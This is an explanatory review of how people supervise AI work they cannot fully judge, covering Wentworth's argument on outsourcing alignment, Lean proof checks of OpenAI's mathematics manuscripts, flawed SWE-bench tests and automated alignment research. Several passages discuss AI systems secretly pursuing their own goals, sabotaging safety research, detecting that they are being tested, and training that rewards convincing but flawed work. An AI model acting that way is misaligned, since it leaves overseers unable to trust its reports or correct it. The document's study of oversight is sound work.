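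Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, are more hopeful about experienced workers and more worried about newcomers. They describe an accountant they call Maya, who had fifteen years of experience in restaurant accounting. Her managers asked her to build a live revenue dashboard in Power BI, a data-analysis program she had never used. She built it with ChatGPT's help, although she didn't understand the code as a programmer would. She could check the results against her existing spreadsheets and accounting records, which the dashboard had to match. She noticed the mistake when the AI system returned figures for a whole financial year instead of the particular days she had asked for.

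Like the programmers with their written brief, Maya could use her records to work out what the answer should be without relying on the AI system. But the records covered only what she had been tracking. She couldn't use a revenue spreadsheet, for example, to check whether the dashboard let the wrong staff see the figures. She also needed help from a controller in Mexico City, whom she met through a WhatsApp group and who showed her how to structure her data. She said that ChatGPT couldn't have told her what her company's particular database needed. Rousse and Scapini took her story from a consulting job that one of them had led, so it shows that this kind of supervision can work, but not how often it does.

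She could catch errors because she had done accounts for fifteen years. Rousse and Scapini fear that fewer people will get that experience, because AI seems to be reducing employment most sharply in junior jobs. They cite two 2025 studies that found this pattern, but note that researchers still disagree about its cause. If companies stop hiring beginners because AI can do their work, they may eventually run short of people who know enough to check the AI's work.

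They propose a redesigned apprenticeship in which beginners use AI but also do some of the work by hand. A trainee accountant would compare AI output with examples whose correct answers are known, hear from a mentor why a result is or isn't good enough, and practise working out why the AI system failed. The second half of the coding experiment gives some reason to think this could help, since people found more faults after learning how they had done. But the examples can include only mistakes a mentor already knows about. A trainee who learns to spot them all may be as sure of herself as the nursing students who caught nearly every error with the gloves.

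## What changes when the work is beyond the supervisor's understanding?

The kennel lawyer knew how to draft a business sale, and most of the programmers in the coding experiment could presumably have written the six functions themselves. But people also delegate work they couldn't do at all. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, John Wentworth (2023) argues that this usually goes wrong, mainly because the person delegating knows too little. Wentworth works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want, which some researchers hope to hand to AI systems.

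### Seven perpendicular lines

Wentworth starts with a comedy sketch called "The Expert". A client asks for seven red lines, all strictly perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains at length that nobody can draw them, but the client concludes that the job is possible in principle.

A client who knows this little misunderstands the expert, and each may leave the meeting sure that the other has understood. A well-meaning expert then has to guess what the client needs and may guess wrong, while a less scrupulous one can deliver something that looks right and hide its faults.

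Wentworth thinks the sketch is too optimistic, because it includes a real expert. Someone who can't judge the work can't reliably judge the people offering to do it, and may well hire a person who is equally clueless. He quotes the programmer Paul Graham, who blamed the ugliness of American cars on bosses with bad taste. These bosses couldn't solve the problem by hiring a great designer, because they wouldn't recognise one.

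The supervisor also tends not to notice when the work has failed. People usually improve things by seeing what goes wrong and fixing it, but she can't do that if every attempt looks like a success.

Better software design can prevent some of these mistakes. Wentworth describes an aircraft whose flap and landing-gear levers were identical and side by side, so pilots coming in to land kept retracting the wheels. The designers put a small rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever, but they could do this only because they knew which mistake pilots were making. A designer who doesn't understand a field won't know what its users are likely to get wrong.

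### Is the example out of date?

Wentworth's main example involves GPT-3, a 2020 language model that continued whatever text it was given. Someone asks it whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed. It predicts the words that would typically follow such a question on the internet, so its answer has little to do with the plan. A colleague inspects the model's internals and confirms that it is only predicting text. Their boss, relieved that the model isn't trying to deceive anyone, decides to trust the answer.

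Few people would make exactly this mistake now that developers train assistants to answer questions. Even in 2023, Wentworth expected at least 30% of the people who wanted to outsource alignment to find the mistake obvious, and he said real failures would be subtler.

A boss could reason the same way about a model of any age, though. This one had one danger in mind, found no sign of it, and took that as assurance that there were no others. A boss in 2026 could establish that a model honestly believes its plan is safe and still not ask whether the model is able to judge that.

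Another part of the argument has held up less well. Wentworth compared prompting a model to hiring, and said that people who can't recognise expert work can't reliably get a model to produce it. In mathematics and programming, users now often get competent work without special skill, partly because developers can train models on problems with checkable answers. Where nobody can check the answers, developers can't reliably recognise expert work either. Wentworth had already pointed out that people who can't tell expert thinking from imitation can't reliably reward expert thinking in training.

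### When the buyer never finds out

Credence goods are things whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using them. The economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term in 1973. A shopper can see a coat's colour before buying it, and a diner can judge a meal after eating it. But a driver whose car runs again after an expensive repair may never learn whether a cheaper one would have worked.

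Many contracts are credence goods. The kennel agreement wasn't, at least as far as the licence was concerned, because the buyer discovered the fault the next morning. Suppose instead that the agreement had a weak clause about who pays if an employee sues over something that happened before the sale. If no employee ever sues, she will go on thinking it was a good agreement and recommend the lawyer to her friends, who will then trust him on the opinion of someone who couldn't judge his work.

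In the economic problem, the seller usually knows more than the buyer and may take advantage of it. A garage might replace a part that works, or charge for one it never fitted. Guarantees and second opinions give the buyer some protection. When a supervisor and an AI system have both overlooked something, nobody is cheating, so making the system more honest doesn't help. A second opinion can still help if it comes from someone who knows more than either of them.

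### People delegate what they cannot do all the time

Several people replied to Wentworth that his argument proves too much, since most office jobs exist because somebody delegated the work. Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive at the time, couldn't have designed an iPhone by himself, and the head of Boeing couldn't design a whole aircraft, but both companies make products that work.

Wentworth answered that when people delegate successfully, at least one of three things is usually true:

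- They could have done the work themselves.
- The real aim is to keep up appearances for other people who can't judge the work either.
- The product is standardised, like a simple will, so it needs little original thought.

He added that experts can often spot one another's bad work when clients can't, as doctors can spot bad medical care that patients miss. He saw problems as the default, not a certainty, and expected mediocre results more often than complete failure.

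His answer about Apple and Boeing is less convincing. He said that the boss needs to be able to do each piece of the work, except the standardised parts. He guessed that Steve Jobs more or less could, that Cook couldn't, and that Boeing's planes are probably "wildly suboptimal". It is hard to see what evidence could count against his argument if even a plane that flies can support it, on the grounds that a better one might have existed.

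Wentworth's uncle is a better example. The uncle, who has a septic business, hired someone to write a simple app to track customers. The app was slow and full of bugs. One commenter objected that nobody needs to write code to notice that an app is slow. Wentworth agreed, and said his uncle had noticed. But his uncle couldn't afford to pay one developer after another until he found a good one, and Wentworth doubted that his uncle knew how much better the app could have been.

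Wentworth's concession about standardised work matters a great deal for AI supervision, because much of what people delegate, including kennel sales, is routine for somebody. The argument is much stronger for work that has no established experts. Wentworth puts aligning systems much smarter than people in that category, since nobody has such a system to test.

Delegation can also fail when the client understands the work well. In *Useful Outsourcing Is Hard*, Gwern describes writing a short essay on why cats bite people who are stroking them. The language models of the time, such as Claude 3.5, seemed to have all the relevant facts, but their advice contributed less than 5% of the essay's value. They lacked Gwern's notes, style and habits of linking. Gwern suggests asking whether a capable person working for free and only by email could have done the job, because if not, the obstacle isn't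 the AI's lack of intelligence.

Gwern struggled mostly with unknown knowns that were missing from the prompt. Gwern could also see immediately that the drafts were useless, whereas Wentworth's client would have published them.

### Easier than what?

The other common reply is that checking work is easier than producing it. One commenter said Wentworth's argument would even prove that P equals NP, which means roughly that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. A large sudoku, for example, can take hours to fill in but only minutes to check. Nobody has proved or disproved that P equals NP, but most computer scientists think it is false, and so that some problems are far easier to check than to solve.

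A later reviewer of Wentworth's post argued similarly that people can often understand ideas they couldn't have invented. If that were mostly false, the reviewer argued, someone who solved alignment would be no better at convincing people than someone who hadn't. The reviewer still worried that an AI's good performance elsewhere might not carry over to a real problem on which people can't test its advice, and that a reckless company might follow reckless advice. But the reviewer thought people could get some value from outsourcing if they were cautious enough.

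Wentworth replied to the comparison with computer science that problems in that field are formally stated. A sudoku player doesn't have to wonder whether the rules capture what they want, but in practice delegation often fails because the instructions don't capture what the person delegating wants.

The two sides are mostly discussing different problems. Checking work is usually easier than producing it when the supervisor already knows the criteria, but Wentworth is worried about criteria the supervisor doesn't know. A supervisor can confirm in a few minutes that the kennel agreement covers the price, the lease, the equipment, the bookings and the employees. Working out that it should also cover the licence is a separate task, and having a finished draft may not make that task much quicker.

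One commenter proposed three conditions for a non-expert to outsource work safely: the result is easy to judge, the client can credibly offer a reward for it, and someone is capable of producing it. John F. Kennedy could have offered $500 million for a moon landing without knowing any rocket science, because anyone could see whether the astronauts landed and came home. But if he had also wanted cheap rockets afterwards, he would have had to think of that before announcing the prize.

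The same commenter suggested that if people can't check a solution to alignment, they can't find one themselves either. Wentworth said this treats human understanding as fixed, when people can learn more about a subject and then check more of it. He also saw no substitute for this learning. He imagined the client from the sketch hiring someone to devise a test for perpendicular lines, so that she would only have to check the test. He thought she would do better to draw some lines on paper herself.

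Wentworth's main advice to clients is therefore to study the subject. He expects even partial understanding to help. A boss who had thought about dangers other than deception would be more likely to notice what was wrong with the GPT-3 answer, though he might still miss it. Wentworth admits that people sometimes know just enough to hurt themselves, but he blames overconfidence rather than the knowledge. The two may be hard to separate, since Atir and Dunning found that a first course in finance made students more likely to claim to know terms that didn't exist.

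### Ten unlisted requirements

Suppose a piece of work has to meet ten requirements that nobody has written down, and the worker meets each one with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of meeting all ten is p¹⁰, which is about 60% when p is 0.95 and about 90% when p is 0.99.

Now suppose the supervisor thinks of k of the ten and makes sure the work meets them. Only the other 10 − k are left to chance, so the probability that the work is acceptable is p to the power 10 − k.

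| Requirements the supervisor thinks of | Worker meets each 95% of the time | Worker meets each 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 90% |
| Five | 77% | 95% |
| Eight | 90% | 98% |

A supervisor who thinks of eight requirements gets about the same result from the weaker worker as a supervisor who thinks of none gets from the better one. Better AI systems could therefore make up for a lot of ignorance. But harder tasks probably have more requirements, and even the better worker meets all of them only about 60% of the time when there are fifty.

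The table also assumes that the supervisor is as likely to think of a requirement the worker tends to miss as any other. Suppose instead that the worker always meets eight well-known requirements and meets each of two obscure ones three times in four. The average is still 95%, but the chance of meeting all ten is 56%. A supervisor who knows only the eight well-known requirements doesn't improve that chance, while one who knows only the two obscure ones gets acceptable work every time. The kennel sale is closer to this case, since the lawyer knew about price and leases, which the system that wrote the draft could also handle.

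Real failures may not be independent either. A worker who got everything right 95% of the time and everything wrong the other 5% would have the same average accuracy, but would produce flawless work 95% of the time instead of 60%.

### What a proof checker leaves open

Mathematicians have an unusually good way to check one requirement, because a computer can check every step of an argument written in Lean, a programming language for proofs. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, along with many Lean proofs. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results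 had a Lean version.

Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, supports the view that checking is easier than producing. OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. It said its model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and 17 hours to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Someone who knows nothing about fluids can run Lean and learn that the formal proof is valid.

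The Lean proof checker confirms only that the formal statement follows from the rules of mathematics. A person still has to read that statement and its definitions to decide whether it is the theorem they wanted. They also have to compare the Lean code with the written paper, because the two can contain different arguments.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, used school algebra to show how a formal check can pass even though the original proof is wrong. They took a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and wrote a bad proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write the argument in Lean. It returned a proof with the correct factorisation, and the checker accepted it. A user who saw only that the code had passed could easily have believed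 that the original argument was sound.

They found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work. One lemma in the written paper states a bound that requires four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean theorem proves a weaker bound that requires five. When they told GPT-6 Astra that they were worried about this lemma, it found the discrepancy in less than four minutes, but someone first had to wonder whether the two versions agreed.

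Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is true and don't claim the written proof is wrong. OpenAI has said its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, according to *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* in the Hindustan Times. Nearly two months after the announcement, mathematicians were still trying to follow the reasoning.

A theorem can also be true and properly proved without being new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found solutions already in the literature. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, marks a problem as open when he personally doesn't know of a solution. A correct Lean version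 of any of those solutions would have passed the proof check.

Proof checkers don't test whether a paper credits earlier work either. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results in an earlier set from Astra used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the October manuscripts in his own field. Only seven seemed notable to him, and only one had a Lean verification, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

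It isn't clear that anyone wanted all of these theorems. Some of the questions were very specific or went against what experts believed, and several mathematicians doubted that a person at OpenAI would have thought of them. They suggested that the model had posed these questions itself. OpenAI didn't answer Scientific American's question about this, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

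Mathematicians already know that a paper should be new, readable and fair to earlier work, so these requirements were not unknown unknowns for them. They could be unknown unknowns for an executive or a journalist who hears that a computer has verified a result and concludes that the paper is good.

The collection also contained ordinary mistakes. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction in the other two, which depended on the first. It also revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites OpenAI as saying that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. He is most worried about the proofs that nobody has checked in Lean.

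### Tests that experts had already approved

Programmers rely on automated tests in much the same way, but people have to write the tests. SWE-bench is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems. A model has to fix real problems in open-source Python software, and its fixes are then run against tests it can't see. Some of the original tasks were unfair, so OpenAI hired software engineers to screen them. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and in August 2024 OpenAI published the 500 it kept as SWE-bench Verified.

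Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138 tasks the company had re-examined. At least six engineers had looked at each task. OpenAI chose these tasks because its o3 model had not solved them consistently, so the figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 tasks were perfect, about one in six of the benchmark's 500 tasks would be faulty.

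Some of the tests enforced requirements that the task description never mentioned. One test required a function named "get_annotation", so a correct fix failed if the model chose another name. Another task's description mentioned only one of the three problems that the original programmer had fixed, but the tests checked all three. These tests rejected good work, which is the opposite error from accepting work with a silent defect.

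The engineers who screened the tasks in 2024 were looking for the right kinds of fault, overly specific tests and vague descriptions, but they missed many examples. Evidently, even careful people can misapply a stated criterion.

Trial and error did eventually work here, because a strong model kept failing the same tasks, which gave OpenAI a reason to look at them again. It also helped that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which was suspicious. In its written reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a detail from the software's release notes that the task had not supplied, which suggested that it had seen the material in training. Tests that accept bad code get less attention, since people rarely investigate a passing result.

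OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, and withdraws OpenAI's earlier recommendation of the benchmark as a replacement. Some of the tests covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix could pass. Low test coverage was the label human engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while an AI-assisted review gave that label to 4.1%. The engineers saw only the 286 of 731 tasks that an automated filter had flagged, so they could not find broken tasks that the filter had missed.

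### Problems that decision-makers can see

People who decide whether to release an AI system are clients in Wentworth's sense, since they rely on work they often can't judge. Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, separates legible safety problems, which company leaders and policymakers can understand, from illegible ones, which are obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. He thinks these decision-makers are unlikely to release a system while a legible problem looks unsolved, but they may release one with an unsolved illegible problem.

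Wei Dai concludes that solving a legible problem can leave less time for the illegible ones, because it removes a reason to delay the release. Dai also argues that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for a solution.

The kennel sale shows how this could happen on a small scale. If the lawyer had been unable to settle the wording of the loose warranty, he might have held the agreement back for a week, and in that time someone might have mentioned the licence. Nobody would leave faults in a contract for that reason. One commenter was similarly suspicious of any argument that an obvious improvement is harmful because of how other people will react to it.

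Another commenter questioned whether leaders would stop even for problems they can see. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. If leaders would go ahead anyway, solving visible problems doesn't speed up the release, and it may be the most useful work available. The same commenter suspected that people neglect many obscure problems for good reason. Wei Dai also mentions a counterargument from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that some visible problems must be solved before less visible ones can be.

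Wei Dai lists his own examples in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, also from 2025. One is that AI may favour attackers over defenders, so better defences may not make people safe. He somewhat despairs of explaining all the problems to the people who matter, but hopes future AI advisers might understand them.

In the comments on his earlier post, he agreed that the most important illegible problem might be that leaders don't realise they shouldn't decide based on legible problems alone. Leaders could accept this without understanding any of the illegible problems, but they still wouldn't know how long to wait.

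## Is AI work harder to check than a human expert's?

The company leaders in Wei Dai's argument may soon have to judge safety research done by AI agents. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a plan in which each generation of agents helps people work out how to make the next one safe. The research leads to an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the risk that the next system is secretly pursuing its own goals. If the risk looks low enough, the company deploys the system.

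Bowkis and colleagues, researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, assume that the agents doing the research aren't sabotaging it. They argue that the assessment could still be badly wrong without anyone noticing, and that its errors would be harder to spot than those in human research.

Human reviewers don't set a high standard for catching errors. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), reviewers in controlled trials found only a quarter to a third of the errors or weaknesses that experimenters had inserted into manuscripts, and training them helped little.

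### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

A crisp task has clear criteria for success, so people can verify the result and experts reliably agree about it. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are crisp tasks. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and competent judges may disagree about whether someone has done it well. Most work lies between the two. In the kennel sale, checking that the draft states the agreed price is crisp, while deciding whether a warranty protects the buyer well enough is fuzzy.

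Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't explain how. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding what a body of research implies. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905.

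Physicists had time to correct that mistake, but a company that releases a dangerous system after a mistaken assessment may not get another attempt.

Tasks with clear criteria for success often include subtasks that require judgment. For example, an agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, what situations to create and how to interpret the model's responses. A reviewer can confirm that the agent ran every test correctly and still not notice that it never tested for something important.

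### Why AI errors might be harder to spot

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect AI work to be harder to check than a human expert's. Training favours work that people approve of, agents make unfamiliar kinds of mistake, their mistakes are correlated, they produce a lot of work, and people may be unable to follow their arguments.

Training on people's approval, as in the feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues describe, tends to remove the errors that reviewers notice and leave the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system makes 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, or 74 in total. If training then removes errors in the same proportions, 8 obvious and 18 subtle errors remain. The same reviewers will catch only about 9 of these 26, or 35%.

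The work has still improved, because the reviewers now miss about 17 errors instead of 26. Training would leave more hidden errors than before only if it also created new ones, perhaps by teaching the system to make weak arguments sound convincing. Bowkis and colleagues think errors could become harder to spot this way, but they don't measure the effect. They also say that many of the errors AI now makes on complex research, including persuasive but false proofs, are fairly easy to catch. Human researchers want approval too, so the claim is that AI training selects for approval more strongly.

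Some evidence suggests that approval can depend on presentation. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a study in which AI reviewers scored a paper differently when its rhetoric changed but its content didn't. This result doesn't show how much presentation would sway human reviewers.

Reviewers look where people usually go wrong, so they can miss unfamiliar mistakes. In a hypothetical example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent designs a test of whether a model is hiding its goals and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model can read the name and learn that it is being tested, which may spoil the result. A human researcher would be unlikely to choose that name, so a reviewer might not think to check for it, even though fixing it takes seconds. Bowkis and colleagues give no figures for how often reviewers miss such mistakes.

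Researchers have measured correlated errors more. Copies of a model share weights (the numbers set by training), and different models often share training data. Several agents can therefore make the same mistake, and their agreement then looks like confirmation. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine AI judges whose errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes. By a standard formula, n judgements with a correlation of r between each pair are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, so nine judgements would be worth two if r were about 0.44.

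Those results come from judges, and the errors of agents doing research may overlap more or less. Different systems can also complement each other. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) ran several AI reviewers on papers with 100 planted errors. The best reviewer found 71, and together they found 93. Human experts also share assumptions, so evidence that AI errors are correlated doesn't show that they are more correlated than human errors.

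*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that detected use of generative AI is associated with a 36 to 60% higher output of preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. More papers contain more errors in total, and hurried reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of them. The preprint figures don't measure the share of errors that reviewers catch. They also can't show that AI caused the whole increase, because productive researchers may be more likely to use it.

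The fifth reason is a conjecture, mostly about future systems. Their arguments might rely on concepts that people don't have or on patterns in more data than anyone could read. Mathematicians are already struggling to follow OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, but they can at least run the Lean version through a proof checker. A proof checker can't confirm an informal argument that an AI system is safe.

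AI work may be easier to check in one respect, because software can record everything an agent does. In *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, Luo and colleagues tested audits on a balanced set of research with and without hidden methodological failures. Audits of the manuscripts alone were 53.7% accurate, barely better than guessing. With records of how the agents had worked, accuracy rose to 81.5%. Human experts rarely leave such full records. Someone still has to read the agents' records, though, which is harder when there is so much work to check.

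### Ten sound studies and a wrong conclusion

An assessment can also be wrong even when every study behind it is right. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new system is safe. If the papers were independent, together they would make danger very unlikely. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and that theory is wrong, then all ten pieces of evidence fail.

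An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a company initially thinks there is a 50% chance that its system is dangerous. In each study, a safe system always passes, and a dangerous one passes half the time if the theory behind the study is right. There is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case every system passes. A dangerous system therefore has a 55% chance of passing one study (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55).

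If ten studies rely on ten unrelated theories, a dangerous system passes them all with probability 0.55¹⁰, or about 0.25%. If they share one theory, the probability is 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1, or about 10%. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a system that passed every study is dangerous.

| Studies passed | Chance of danger if each study has its own theory | Chance of danger if all share one theory |
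|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 5 | 4.8% | 11.4% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 9.2% |
| 20 | 0.0006% | 9.1% |

After ten studies, a company that wrongly treats the theories as separate will underestimate the chance that its system is dangerous by a factor of about 36. Ten more studies of the same kind would barely change the true chance. But one study that tested the theory itself and reduced the doubt about it from 10% to 1% would lower the chance of danger to about 1.1%.

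Someone has to notice that the ten papers share a theory before anyone can commission that study. A reviewer who reads one paper at a time could correctly approve each one without noticing this, especially if everyone in the field takes the theory for granted.

Bowkis and colleagues consider asking an agent to pick a few key papers, which would leave fewer connections to trace. But people would then have to trust the agent's judgement about which papers matter. The researchers think methods from forecasting and safety engineering may help, such as diagrams of how pieces of evidence depend on one another.

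### Checking by experiment

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, also sees evaluation as a serious obstacle, but he thinks people can evaluate a good deal of AI research. He sorts research by how people judge it. For some work, they only have to check whether a number went up. In what he calls normal science, such as physics or biology, they judge experiments, predictions and mathematics. Judging these is fuzzier, but scientists have a good record of reaching agreement. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, they can only think and argue, and their disagreements tend to last.

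By this test, much alignment research is normal science. Researchers can experiment on AI models quickly and have much more access to their internal workings than neuroscientists have to the brain's. Carlsmith would automate this experimental research first and use it to find better ways of evaluating the rest. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can reproduce them with the model's help. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which kinds of AI assistance help people find them.

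He also expects commercial pressure to help, because companies that want AI to design products or cure cancer need to tell good work from bad and so have reason to invest in better evaluation. But he warns that better methods may arrive too late, and that a flawed safety assessment could be catastrophic, whereas a failed training run usually just wastes a company's time and money. The pressure is also probably weaker where customers never discover a fault, for example when a bad clause in a kennel agreement never comes into play.

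A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* objected that experiments need conceptual work too. The commenter expected that some of the researchers Carlsmith cited were not measuring what they thought they were, and said that only conceptual work could identify which ones. The theory shared by the ten studies is this kind of problem, because running more experiments of the same type doesn't expose it.

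Carlsmith himself says that a safety assessment is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into one judgement. He therefore disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues less than their conclusions suggest. He is most hopeful about individual experiments, while they worry most about what people infer from those experiments. He is also discussing research at the level of the best human experts, where arguments that no person can follow should be less common.

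### Grading the method instead of the answer

Clymer (2025), in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, argues that AI research need not be sloppy just because the people grading it don't know the answers. Graders need to recognise good ways of finding answers, for instance by asking how an agent changes its mind in response to evidence and whether it identifies important uncertainties. He compares them to the sweepers in curling, who only guide a stone that is already moving.

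Clymer suggests training agents on questions that the graders have no strong opinions about, such as how student loan policy will affect university enrolment. Developers could train several agents under slightly different conditions and have them debate a question before giving a combined answer. To test the training, developers could withhold all information from after 2020 and see whether the agents made good forecasts or rediscovered important results. He accepts that the plan fails if the agents aren't mostly trying to do an honest job.

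One commenter replied that critics use "slop" to mean work that is subtly bad and hard to tell from good work. The commenter found that correcting a language model's output seemed to take longer than doing the mathematics from scratch. Clymer answered that agents trained to look for subtle mistakes would find them, "insofar as humans identify the subtle mistakes they make".

He concedes a lot with that condition, because a grader who has never thought of an uncertainty can't mark an agent down for leaving it out. The test with withheld data is the stronger part of his proposal, because later events supply the answer and no grader has to know it in advance. But it works only for questions that already have an answer somewhere.

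### Ten problems with a score

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives the best evidence for the hopeful side. In this study, done in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in smaller models, including flattery, invented facts and leaks of private information.

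For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tested them and shared their results. A separate program scored each trained model on three to five benchmarks. The researchers kept another benchmark hidden from the agents to check whether improvements carried over to new material.

The leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten behaviours, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had proposed ideas for seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

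The agents proposed 1,601 methods, too many for people to check by rerunning them. This mattered less because the benchmarks ranked the methods, so people could concentrate on the best ones. To make the work easier to inspect, each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method before it saw any results.

The agents' methods were often alike. For flattery, 98% followed the approach of one 2023 paper. Bowkis and colleagues describe this kind of overlap, though the agents also read the same survey of earlier work and one another's findings. An AI judge rated the winning methods for two of the behaviours about as novel as the human ideas, so people may not have been much more original.

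One check was supposed to reject any method that made a model significantly worse at general tasks. The selected methods lowered the instruction-following score in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but every one passed. The test samples were small, so the check could reliably catch only a drop of more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues report this and add that the methods may have harmed abilities they didn't measure.

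They also say, citing Bowkis and colleagues, that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. An agent can't improve a score for a problem that nobody has thought to measure.

### Two questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, a different kind of task. The agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was whether researchers could break an AI model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing its weights. The other was how to build an alarm that would go off when a model that makes predictions from tables of data became much less accurate on new data.

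Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and computing time for experiments. The original authors, who had worked on the questions for months, then reviewed the agents' papers. Kirgis and colleagues wanted expert reviewers because ordinary conference review is unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

The agents handled the engineering well. They fixed faulty computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents had abandoned their more ambitious ideas early after small, weak tests, then written at length about what hadn't worked. A repeat of the second task with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had similar problems.

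Neither reviewer found it hard to reach a verdict. David Africa, reviewing the personality paper, rated his confidence at 4 out of 5, and Viet Nguyen, reviewing the other, rated his at 5. Africa called the agent's choices "bizarre, and hard to understand". Unfamiliar mistakes can therefore make a reviewer suspicious, but the reviewers would have missed any that looked normal. Nobody had planted errors in the papers, so the ones they missed can't be counted.

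A careful reader from another field could have raised some of their objections. Nguyen, for example, complained that the agent had tried a few internal signals, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could. The agents' own AI reviewers raised many of the same objections, including this one, and never recommended acceptance. But they listed the fatal flaws among many minor ones, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Since both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether those AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

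Expertise mattered more for noticing what was missing. Africa saw that the agent should have compared its trained models with one trained on ordinary instructions. He also knew that the harmful behaviour the agent had failed to produce is hard to produce, and suspected that the agent's small, homemade training data were largely to blame for the failure. Someone without that experience might have accepted the failure as a finding. Nguyen recognised that the agent's recommended method was very close to earlier work by two groups. He had also worked with the signals the agent tested and could confirm that they don't work, but he rejected the broader claim.

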